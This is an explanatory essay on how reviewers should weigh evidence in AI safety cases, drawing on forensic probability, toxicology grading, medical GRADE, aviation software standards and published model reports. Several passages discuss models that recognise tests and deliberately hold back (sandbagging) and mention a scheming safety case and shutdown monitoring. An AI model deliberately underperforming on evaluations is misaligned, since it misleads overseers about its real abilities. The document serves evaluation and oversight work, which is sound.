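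Doubt about whether a report is reliable weakens a single strong result more than several weaker, independent ones. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, compares one piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten billion with ten independent pieces that each multiply them by ten. If all the evidence is reliable, the two are equally strong. But if there is a 1% chance that a report is worthless, the single piece can multiply the odds by no more than about 100. Ten pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of being worthless, still multiply them by about four billion.

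It matters a great deal that the tests are separate. If one company's staff ran all ten with the same software, a single fault could make all ten worthless, so together they would be worth no more than the one strong result.

### Evidence that shares a weakness

Suppose two tests each miss 30% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, only 9% of dangerous models pass both tests. If the tests miss the same models, 30% pass both, and the second test adds nothing. In either case, a developer whose model passes both tests can truthfully report two clean results.

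Most real pairs of tests probably fall in between. Suppose 20% of dangerous models would recognise any test of this type and hold back, and each test also misses an eighth of the others. Each test then misses 30%, as before. Two of them together miss about 21%, and a hundred would still miss 20%. To miss fewer than that, the testers need a method that works on a model that is holding back.

For this reason, new evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. If the same virologists repeated their two months of work, they would almost certainly get the same answer whether or not the model was dangerous, so the reviewer should give the repeat very little weight. A different team using different methods could more easily find a danger the virologists missed, so the reviewer should give its clean result more weight.

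A long run of agreeing results can even count against the claim. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a police line-up in which every witness picks out the suspect. On the paper's figures, a witness in a fair line-up picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Even if the suspect is guilty, a witness is more likely to pick him in a biased line-up than in a fair one, so each further identification makes bias more probable.

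Testers should be similarly uneasy when a model fails every item in a test, including easy ones that weaker models pass. Faulty testing software or a habit of refusing would explain that pattern better than a lack of ability.

Safety engineers have studied the same problem under the name of multi-legged arguments, in which two or more separate lines of reasoning support one claim. They had long used diverse backup systems to make equipment more reliable. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether diverse arguments could similarly increase confidence in a claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007) then worked through a simplified example in detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

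In one example, the claim is that a safety system's software will fail on fewer than one in every 1,000 occasions when it is needed. Engineers test the software thousands of times and see no failures, and they also prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Although these kinds of evidence look very different, an error in the specification could undermine both. The proof would show only that the software meets a faulty specification. If the test oracle, which determines whether each response counts as correct, was derived from the same specification, the tests might accept the same wrong responses.

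In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together reduce it to 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent would have given 1.4%. In another example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The two legs together leave a doubt of about 0.02% if the oracle would always be right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle would always be wrong too.

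In the virus case, the list of laboratory steps serves as the specification. If the company's staff and the outside virologists both work from a list that omits an important step, neither will test the model on that step, however different their methods are.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases where favorable evidence lowered confidence. In one, the expert is initially 99.6% confident in the claim, but confidence drops to 67% after the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure. With the figures they chose, even software built to a correct specification would fail about seven times on average in that many tests, so a perfect record suggests that the oracle is missing failures. The chance of a faulty oracle rises from under 1% to 47%. In another case, successful testing alone gives 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowers it to 96.7%.

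They found these cases through a computer search, and they say that some of the beliefs involved seem unrealistic. They take no position on how often real experts would run into the problem. So the cases are a poor reason to distrust second lines of evidence in general, and a second line helped in most of their examples. But the cases do show that a reviewer can't simply count favourable results and has to ask what else could have produced them.

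A reviewer can seldom be sure that two pieces of evidence are independent, and it is not obvious how much she should deduct for that doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence in a claim and an automated analysis of the code provides 90%. If the two are independent, they jointly provide 99.5%. If the reviewer is only 90% confident that they are independent enough, the recommended calculation multiplies 99.5% by 90%, which gives 89.5%. This seems too harsh, because the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and the testing does not become worthless when the analysis overlaps with it. If overlap only cancels the analysis's contribution, the answer is about 99%.

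### Claims that must all be true

When several tests check the same claim, one can catch an error that another misses. But when a safety case needs several claims to be true, it fails if any one is false, so each added claim lowers confidence in the case. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of five independent claims should be about 77% confident that all five are true.

If the five claims are either all true or all false, a reviewer who is 95% confident in each can be 95% confident in the whole set. In the worst case, where no two can be false at the same time, her confidence in the set is 75%. Assuming independence overstates the strength of a set of tests that share a weakness, but it understates how confident she can be in a chain of claims that share one.

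Barrett and colleagues applied the arithmetic to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This required monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within five days, and the company to switch the system off within one more. For illustration, they assumed that the evidence supported these three claims with 60%, 90% and 80% confidence.

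Multiplying those figures gives 43%. But each piece of evidence also depended on a supporting assumption, for example that a drill of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency, and the argument also assumed that the three steps would follow one another without delay. Including all seven components reduced confidence in the claim to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and so does not need the claims to be independent, gave zero.

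Barrett and colleagues then calculated that a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in this one fragment. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any component, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

They suspected that the method was part of the problem. The same budget and the same people might support all three steps, so the claims were not independent. And because every added claim brings some doubt, a more thorough safety case tends to score lower. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending multiplication for general use, but when they re-examined this example, they concluded that it was the right method here. Each step depends on the one before, and the example's developers had already defined detection and removal that way, so the low figure was a fair result of the inputs.

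Penalizing a developer for being thorough is harder to justify, and the same weakness lets a developer raise its score by deleting a claim. Leaving out an assumption amounts to scoring it at 100%, so the reviewer can correct the score by adding her own estimate for any assumption the developer left out.

### Whether to put numbers on confidence

For a frontier model, most of the inputs to these calculations are guesses. Nobody has measured the 90% detection rate in the virus example, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in their software example were "plucked from the air". Littlewood and Wright's idealised model has only six variables, but an expert would have to supply twelve numbers to use it. Its results surprised even Littlewood and Wright, who took this as a warning against trusting the output of such models without examining how they behave.

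Many practitioners share this distrust. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners in the study mentioned earlier had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Graydon and Holloway complained that people who propose such methods mostly offer worked examples, when they should test the methods in experiments or against historical cases.

To get more repeatable inputs, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus. They then used the panel to estimate the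 chance that each of eight defeaters to the cyber safety case was valid. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and ten repeated runs produced similar figures.

The forecasting test is some evidence that the panel's figures are informative, although questions about news events differ from questions about whether an evaluation missed a capability. The agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so the reviewer should consider that they may agree because they share a bias.

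People may also believe a risk estimate just because it is a number. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates when engineers were seriously worried about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials described the chances of success as "fair", and decision-makers understood this in different ways.

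A reviewer who distrusts the numbers can use ordered categories instead and keep most of the structure of the calculations above as rules for grading evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, for instance, used five verbal categories. A clean result earns a high grade only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the same test. Serious doubt about whether the process took place as described limits the grade, however impressive the description. A second result with the same weakness as the first does not raise the grade. A conclusion that depends on several claims gets a grade no higher than that of the weakest claim.

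A reviewer who rates evidence as "strong" or "weak" should define each category in terms of the test, so that readers don't interpret the labels differently. "Strong" might mean that she has confirmed the process and would be surprised if a dangerous model passed. "Weak" might mean that a dangerous model would pass more often than not.

Categories are bad at showing how small doubts add up across several claims, and the rule about the weakest claim doesn't help. Rough numbers are useful here if the reviewer tries several and checks what changes. If she raises the starting chance of danger in the virus example from 1% to 50%, the chance that remains after a confirmed 90% process rises from about 0.1% to 9.5%, so she shouldn't rely much on any single figure. The order of the four processes in the table stays the same throughout. But if she raises her doubt about what the testers did from 5%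 to 20%, the claimed perfect process goes from better than the confirmed one to worse, so her time is better spent finding out what they did than refining the estimate.

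## How evidence is graded in toxicology, medicine and aviation software

Regulators of chemicals, medicines and aircraft have graded other people's evidence for decades, and each field has a written method for doing so. Toxicologists rate individual studies. Medical guideline writers rate all the evidence on one outcome of a treatment. Aviation authorities mostly check that a software developer has completed a prescribed list of tasks.

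### Klimisch categories and Good Laboratory Practice

A company that wants to sell a pesticide or an industrial chemical submits studies of its toxicity, and an assessor at the regulator decides which are reliable enough to use. The usual method comes from three scientists at the chemical company BASF and is known by the name of the first, Klimisch (1997), in *A systematic-approach for evaluating the quality of experimental toxicological and ecotoxicological data*. The assessor compares each study with accepted test methods, looks at how well its authors documented it, and puts it in one of four categories:

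- **Reliable without restrictions:** the study followed an accepted test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice.
- **Reliable with restrictions:** it departed from the guideline in some respects but is still sound enough to use.
- **Not reliable:** its method had serious deficiencies, or it used an unsuitable test system.
- **Not assignable:** its authors reported too little for anyone to judge, for instance because they published only an abstract.

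Regulators generally base risk assessments on studies in the top two categories and use the others, if at all, as supporting information.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a standard for how a laboratory organises and records its work. A named study director signs the plan before the study starts and is responsible for the whole study. Staff follow written procedures and archive the raw data so that others could reconstruct the study years later. A quality assurance team with no part in the study checks that these rules are followed, and government inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies.

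The standard was a response to fraud. TDR/WHO's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001) reports that American inspectors in the 1970s found, among other problems, laboratories that replaced animals that had died during a study with untreated ones and did not record the swap. The worst offender was Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories of its day. The US Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests done by the laboratory, and a court sentenced three of the laboratory's staff to prison for falsifying data.

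GLP also helps trade. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), a participating country must accept a study from any other if the laboratory followed GLP and the OECD's test guidelines. But it only has to accept the study as data, and each country decides for itself what the results mean.

That is a sensible division, because GLP gives an assessor good reason to believe that a report describes what happened in the laboratory, but much less reason to think that the experiment could have found harm. GLP is "not directly concerned with the scientific design of a study", according to the TDR/WHO handbook, so it does not establish what the previous section called the detection rate. The Klimisch categories combine the conduct and the design of a study in a single rating. Kase, Korkaric and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating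 ecotoxicity Data (CRED)*, warn that assessors may therefore put a GLP study in the top category automatically, even if it has an obvious flaw such as too many deaths among the untreated animals.

### The bisphenol A dispute

Bisphenol A, a chemical used to make some plastics and food-can linings, mimics the hormone oestrogen. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both considered it safe at the levels people were exposed to. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, objected that the agencies had relied on a few industry-funded GLP studies and set aside hundreds of academic and government studies, many of which reported harm at low doses, mainly because these did not follow GLP. Some of the critics had done that academic and government research themselves.

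Much of the critics' argument concerned positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect, to show whether the experiment can detect it. In two of the industry studies, mice given diethylstilbestrol, a strong synthetic oestrogen, showed no effect either. A US government expert panel had rejected both studies for this reason, because an experiment that fails to detect the effect of a known oestrogen can't show that a suspected one has no effect. The third study, which followed GLP like the other two, used a strain of rat that, according to the critics, responds to the oestrogen in contraceptive pills only at more than 100 times the dose that women take.

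The agencies relied most on a newer mouse study led by Rochelle Tyl of the research institute RTI International. Its positive control did work, but Myers and colleagues argued that it needed such a high dose of oestrogen that the experiment would have missed the effects of a much weaker substance like bisphenol A at realistic doses. They also noticed that the untreated mice's prostates weighed over 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and suspected that the staff had weighed surrounding tissue too.

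Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, replied that her mice had shown some effects at a tenth of that dose. Animals need more of a hormone by mouth than by injection, she wrote, and people take in bisphenol A almost entirely by mouth. Prostates grow with age, and those of her mice were within the published range. She also had 28 mice of each sex in every group, whereas the study that first raised concern about prostates had six or seven males per group. Two larger studies had failed to reproduce that study's result.

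The failed positive controls were in those two larger studies. Tyl answered that nobody had ever replicated the claim that such a low dose of diethylstilbestrol affects the prostate, so the lack of an effect proved nothing about the experiments. Her point is a good one whatever the truth about bisphenol A, because a positive control tests an experiment only if both sides agree beforehand that it should produce the effect.

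Other scientists disagreed about the industry studies. A committee of the German Society of Toxicology concluded in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* that the criticism of them was unjustified. vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, argued that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found effects at low doses and that no industry-funded study had. That pattern is suspicious, but either group could have produced it. Industry may have chosen insensitive methods, or academics may have published small studies that found effects and left the others unpublished.

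For its 2023 assessment, EFSA changed its approach and considered academic studies alongside the guideline ones. It cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000 (EFSA, 2023). The new limit rests on an academic study in which mice exposed to bisphenol A before and after birth had more of one type of immune cell. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which requires GLP, disagreed, and a joint report by EFSA and EMA (2023) lists the choice of studies among their differences. Several of the 2008 critics supported EFSA in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2023).

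Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024), in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, reviewed the mouse study for a commission of the German Research Foundation. The study's raw data and full protocols were not available, and its published paper did not list the contents of the animals' feed, although ordinary mouse feed often contains soya, which has oestrogen-like effects. Nobody had repeated the experiment, and it was unclear whether more of these cells would harm a mouse, let alone a person. The commission thought the study justified further research but was a poor basis for a limit. It also found that official limits set since 2006 differed by a factor of 250,000.

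The two halves of this dispute concern opposite possible errors. In 2008 the agencies relied on experiments that found no harm but may have been too insensitive to detect it. In 2023 EFSA relied on a finding of harm that may have been a false alarm. Good records help greatly in checking for a false alarm, because an assessor with the raw data can see how the researchers counted the cells. They help much less with an insensitive experiment, because a laboratory can document it perfectly without making it any more sensitive.

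American agencies had already tried to combine good records with sensitive methods. In a programme called CLARITY-BPA, an FDA laboratory ran a guideline study and sent tissue from the animals to 14 academic laboratories, without telling them which treatment each animal had received. The argument continued after the programme, which Leist and colleagues cite as evidence against the immune effect because it found no immune-related harm at much higher doses. Zoeller and colleagues answer that nobody in the programme counted the cells in question, and that the lowest dose affected several organs.

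The European Union has since banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food, with exceptions. Ineris' *Ban on bisphenol A and other bisphenols* dates the ban from 20 July 2026. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia have concluded that current exposure poses no significant risk, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*.

### What a more detailed checklist changed

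CRED, a method that Kase and colleagues helped develop, is meant to keep an ecotoxicity study's label from affecting its rating. Assessors apply the same criteria to an industry report and a journal article. There are 20 criteria for reliability and 13 for relevance, meaning how well the study suits the question, with guidance on each. Klimisch's method has about a dozen criteria for reliability and none for relevance.

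Kase and colleagues compared the two methods with 75 assessors from 12 countries. Each assessor rated two studies by Klimisch's method and, some months later, two others by a draft of CRED. Two of the eight studies used reported the same fish experiment, one as a GLP report by a contract laboratory and the other as a journal article.

With Klimisch's method, assessors rated the GLP report above the article, and all nine who read the report called it reliable. With CRED, the two versions got similar ratings, and 12 of the 19 assessors who read the GLP report called it unreliable. They noticed that there were problems with the dosing and that data for the control group were missing.

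Assessors were generally stricter with CRED. They rated studies as reliable, with or without restrictions, 53% of the time under Klimisch's method and 26% under CRED. In one study, the researchers had used more of an insecticide than can dissolve in water, so the test algae cannot have been exposed to the stated dose. Only one of 17 assessors using Klimisch's method mentioned this, and that assessor still rated the study as usable. With CRED, nearly everyone who rejected the study gave this as a reason. Assessors are supposed to consider solubility under both methods, but CRED makes it a separate item to answer.

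Agreement improved less. Average agreement on reliability rose from 45% to 56%, on a scale where 0% means the assessors split evenly across the three main categories and 100% means they all chose the same one. Agreement fell for three of the eight studies. The assessors' confidence in their own ratings rose more clearly than their agreement did, which is slightly worrying. Since nobody knows the correct ratings, the test can't show that the stricter ones were more accurate.

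The draft also marked some criteria as critical, but the assessors refused to use those markings. They said the same fault could invalidate one kind of test and not matter in another. Their ratings support this, since one assessor called a study unreliable although it met 90% of the criteria, and another accepted a study that met 47%.

### GRADE

In medicine, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a scheme for rating a whole body of evidence. An international group that began meeting in 2000 developed it. The World Health Organization uses it for guidelines, and Cochrane, the network that publishes systematic reviews of treatments, also uses it.

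Raters first list the outcomes that matter to patients and decide which are critical. They then rate each outcome separately, because the same trials may be good evidence about pain and poor evidence about deaths. The rating, called certainty, can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, where researchers only watch what happens to people who did or did not get the treatment, normally starts at low. Raters can then lower the certainty, usually by one or two levels at a time, for any of five reasons:

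- **Risk of bias:** faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they had.
- **Inconsistency:** studies that disagree without a good explanation.
- **Indirectness:** studies of different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision:** too few patients or events, so that the true effect could be quite different.
- **Publication bias:** signs that unfavourable studies exist and nobody has published them.

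Reviewers can raise the grade of evidence if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if it appeared despite likely biases that would have hidden it. These reasons apply mostly to observational evidence.

In an invented example, five randomised trials test a drug for preventing strokes. The evidence starts with a high rating. In the two largest trials, the patients knew whether they were taking the drug and many dropped out, so the raters lower the rating to moderate for risk of bias. The combined estimate is 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 20 fewer to 5 more. Since the drug might do nothing or cause slight harm, the raters go down another level for imprecision. The trials' results are consistent, the patients resemble the ones the guideline is for, and there is no sign of missing trials, so the raters make no further reductions and the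 final rating is low.

The raters publish the reason for each step along with the rating. A reader who thinks the dropouts didn't weaken the evidence can restore that level and call the evidence moderate, and everyone can see where the disagreement is, which a Klimisch category alone doesn't allow.

When a guideline panel needs a single rating across all outcomes, it normally uses the lowest rating given to any critical outcome. This is the same rule as grading a safety case's conclusion no higher than its weakest necessary claim.

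Written reasons seem to help raters agree. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 25 people, all students or members of the GRADE group, to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' score rose from 0.31 to 0.66 and the GRADE members' from 0.27 to 0.72. The raters had training or a stake in the method, and their task was fairly well defined. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013) studied a closely related American scheme and found that agreement depended on how complex the evidence was.

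A grading scheme can get people to agree, and make their reasons visible, without being well calibrated. A high rating should mean that later research will not change the estimate much. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) tested this for the American version of GRADE and found that the ratings were poor predictors of whether estimates would stay stable.

GRADE's starting points resemble the mistake that toxicologists made with GLP, in that a poor trial starts above a good observational study because of its design, but randomisation is a better reason for a head start. Randomisation removes a particular source of error, the tendency of patients who get a treatment to differ from those who don't, whereas GLP compliance is weak evidence that a method suits its question. Even so, the GRADE group has moved away from fixed starting points. Raters who use a sufficiently detailed tool for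 judging bias may now start observational evidence at high and lower it for the faults they find.

### DO-178C

The aviation software standard DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, requires more work from developers when a software failure could do more harm. Before developing the software, engineers work out the worst that could happen to the aircraft if it failed. This sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of them need independent verification, meaning a check by someone who didn't do the work.

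| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A typical objective is that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it. Another is that the tests exercise the code as thoroughly as its level requires. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The developer plans how to meet the objectives and keeps records showing that it has met them, and the aviation authority or its delegates review the plans and sample the records.

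Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more that need independent verification. So the main extra requirement for the most dangerous software is more checking by other people. This is consistent with the arithmetic in the previous section, where confirming that a process was good was worth more than claiming it was perfect.

Under DO-178C, the authority sets the required work before any evidence exists, and the developer either meets the objectives or doesn't, so evidence isn't graded the way it is under GRADE.

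### Whether a good process shows that the product is safe

Safety engineers have argued for decades about standards like this one. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford begin *On Software Certification* with a baby walker, which a certifier puts through precisely defined tests, measuring what happens. They complain that software certifiers look mostly at how the developer worked, which other engineers would not accept, and they argue that reliable software requires tests of the product itself. The computer scientist David Parnas (2011) made the related point that one can certify that reviewers followed the correct procedure but not that they found every error.

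McDermid and Pumfrey (2001) took the objection further in *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?* They argued that standards in different industries prescribe different techniques for software of similar importance, and that there is little evidence that following any of them produces the low failure rates associated with the highest levels. They wanted developers to start from how a particular system could cause harm and collect evidence that it will not. In *Software Certification*, Kelly (2014) still reported no consensus in the standards.

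The best reply is that testing the product isn't enough, because the failure rates that aviation requires are far too low to establish by testing. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* contrasts software with physical systems, which have relatively simple designs and which engineers understand through accurate models and long experience. Software is all design, and often complex, so engineers can't assume that a program that worked yesterday will work on a slightly different input. Some of the confidence in it has to come from how carefully people wrote and checked it. DO-178C also requires tests of the finished code, so the baby walker comparison is a little unfair to it.

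Defenders of the standard also cite the very good safety record of airliners. That record reflects the standard together with backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations, and nobody has built a comparable fleet without the standard. It is therefore good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weak evidence of what the 71 objectives contribute.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show a limit of such objectives. A faulty sensor gave false readings that the nose was too high, and the flight control software repeatedly pushed it down, as its requirements specified. The requirements mistakenly let the software act on one sensor, and Boeing's safety assessment had not treated such an activation as potentially catastrophic. A developer could have met every objective for implementing those requirements correctly and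 still produced software with the same flaw.

Habli and Kelly (2006), in *Process and Product Certification Arguments*, proposed a way to settle most of the dispute. They agreed that sweeping claims such as "we followed the process for the highest level, so the software is safe" are weak. But evidence about the product also depends on process, since a test result is only as reliable as the people and tools that produced it. They would therefore have the developer build the main argument from evidence about the product and support each piece of that evidence with a specific argument about how it was produced. For a test report, the developer would show that the testers were competent, that their tools worked and that they tested the version that will fly.

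*The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* describes a similar 20-year trend among nuclear engineers, who have moved from assessing how manufacturers develop off-the-shelf digital devices towards making explicit safety claims about the devices, with evidence for each.

### Grading AI evidence

A reviewer of an AI safety case should give each test two ratings, one for its records and one for the sensitivity of its method. The records are good if an outsider could use them to reconstruct the test, including every prompt and answer, the exact model version, the scoring rules and any abandoned runs. The method is sensitive if it has a high detection rate.

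If the two employees in the virus example logged every question in their two-day test, it would rate high for records and low for sensitivity. The virologists' method may be sensitive, but if they lost half their transcripts, nobody can confirm that they used it as described. When a test finds no danger, the lower of the two ratings should limit its grade. When it finds danger, sensitivity hardly matters, and the reviewer mainly needs records good enough to rule out a mistake.

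GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating carry over to AI tests with little change:

| Reason | What would lower the grade in the virus case |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Testers counted refusals as failures, or the company's own staff scored the answers knowing which result it wanted |
| Inconsistency | One team got the model through a step and another did not, and nobody knows why |
| Indirectness | Testers used an earlier version of the model, or quiz questions in place of the laboratory steps |
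| Imprecision | Testers tried each step only a few times |
| Publication bias | The company ran other tests and left them out of the safety case |

The regulator should publish such a list before it receives a case. Developers would then know what to fix while they still can, and a reviewer under pressure to approve a release would find it harder to decide afterwards that a fault didn't matter. Setting the size of each deduction in advance would probably be a mistake, for the reason the CRED assessors gave. Refusals, for example, hardly affect a result if the model refuses two questions out of 500, but make it worthless if the model refuses most of them. Leist and colleagues similarly warn against using their list of criteria to exclude studies mechanically. The reviewer should have to consider every reason on the list and write down how far she lowered the grade and why.

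Choosing the starting grade is harder, because AI testing has no design feature with the standing of randomisation. The obvious substitutes, such as "outside experts did it" or "it took two months", are the kind of label that misled assessors about GLP. It would be safer to start every clean result at low and raise it when the testers show that their method finds the dangerous ability in a model known to have it. The argument over diethylstilbestrol suggests that the developer and the reviewer should agree on that model before the test, since otherwise whoever dislikes the outcome can say the control was unfair.

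As in aviation, the regulator can ask for more work and more independent checking where a failure would be worse. But then someone other than the developer has to check the developer's estimate of how bad a failure would be.

A regulator should also test its grading scheme before relying on it. It could give a few dozen reviewers the same eight test reports, as Kase and colleagues did, and include one test written up twice, once as a polished report from a well-known evaluator and once as plain notes. If the polished version gets a better grade for sensitivity, the evaluator's name or the presentation is still influencing the reviewers. With AI, the regulator could go further than the toxicologists by including tests of models whose dangerous abilities it already knows. It could then check whether the reviewers' grades are correct as well as whether they agree.

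## Judging a developer's process from published documents

A reviewer rating a developer's records and methods usually has to start with what the developer has written. Most frontier developers publish a model card, system card or model report for each new model, describing their safety tests and the results. A careful reader can often tell from this document that a test was weak, but it is harder to tell that one was strong, because the developer chose what to include.

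### Two published standards

In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not start enforcing the rules behind the Code until 2 August 2026.

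Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code must test their most advanced models with "high scientific and technical rigour". This has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as possible within the test itself, for instance because testers used enough questions, repeated the runs and kept the test data out of training.
- **External validity:** the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
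- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

Developers may also run lighter checks during development that do not meet this standard, so a reader needs to know which kind of test a report describes.

The other standard is a checklist called STREAM. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for how a developer should report benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller version.

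STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. If the two employees in the virus example described their two-day test honestly, including its shortcuts, their report could score well even though it would show readers that the result is weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

### What to look for in a report

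A reader should first check that the test measures the ability in the claim. A virology quiz may measure book knowledge when the claim is about solving problems in a laboratory. To satisfy STREAM, a developer must name the threat the test concerns, explain why the test suits it, and publish at least one question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons but no example question. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan.

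The developer should also decide what each score would mean before running the test, because a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one that the model has not reached. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A model that scores above 60% may have the skill or may just be good at multiple choice, so it needs further testing.

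The format of the questions can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested its o3 model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about faults in laboratory protocols. The model had to pick the one correct answer to each question. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so it seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published, but a reader who knows the format can at least suspect that the equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability.

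Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems but are harder to mark. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, notes that testers often mark them against a rubric. The reader then needs to know who wrote the rubric, who applied it and how often the markers agreed. If another AI model did the marking, the developer should report whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI markers scored models from their own family higher.

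Elicitation and tools matter most when a test finds no dangerous ability. Developers who sign the EU Code must try at least as hard to bring out an ability as the people who might misuse it, and must give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in real use. Their testers should have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and staff who look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. Testers also need enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests. The two-day test falls short on almost all of these requirements. The two-month test does much better, if the virologists worked as described.

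The reader should also check which version of the model the testers used. If they used an earlier version, STREAM requires the developer to estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released model. If they used the version with every safeguard switched on, a low score may show only that the safeguards worked during the test.

None of the questions on STREAM's checklist mentions sandbagging, so a reader has to look for it separately. The EU Code requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk of it. A statement that testers saw no sign of sandbagging is worth little if they had no way to detect it, so a useful report describes a check that could have exposed a model that was deliberately underperforming, such as reading its reasoning or training a copy on the task and testing it again.

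A score also needs a margin of error. On a test of 33 questions, a model that gets about half right could have a true success rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The report should state the number of questions and runs, and how much the results varied between runs.

Finally, the reader has to judge whether the result carries over to real use. Signatories of the EU Code can help by describing how the test differs from the real setting. Human scores also help. DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder format of the virology test, but a reader of the original chart would still have had little idea how well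 the model was doing.

### How developers' reports have scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two reviewers scored the report separately, and then all three reviewers met to settle disagreements. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and DeepMind's best met 5 of 19. The companies left out different details. For the virology test, DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. The best reporting from all three combined at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria.

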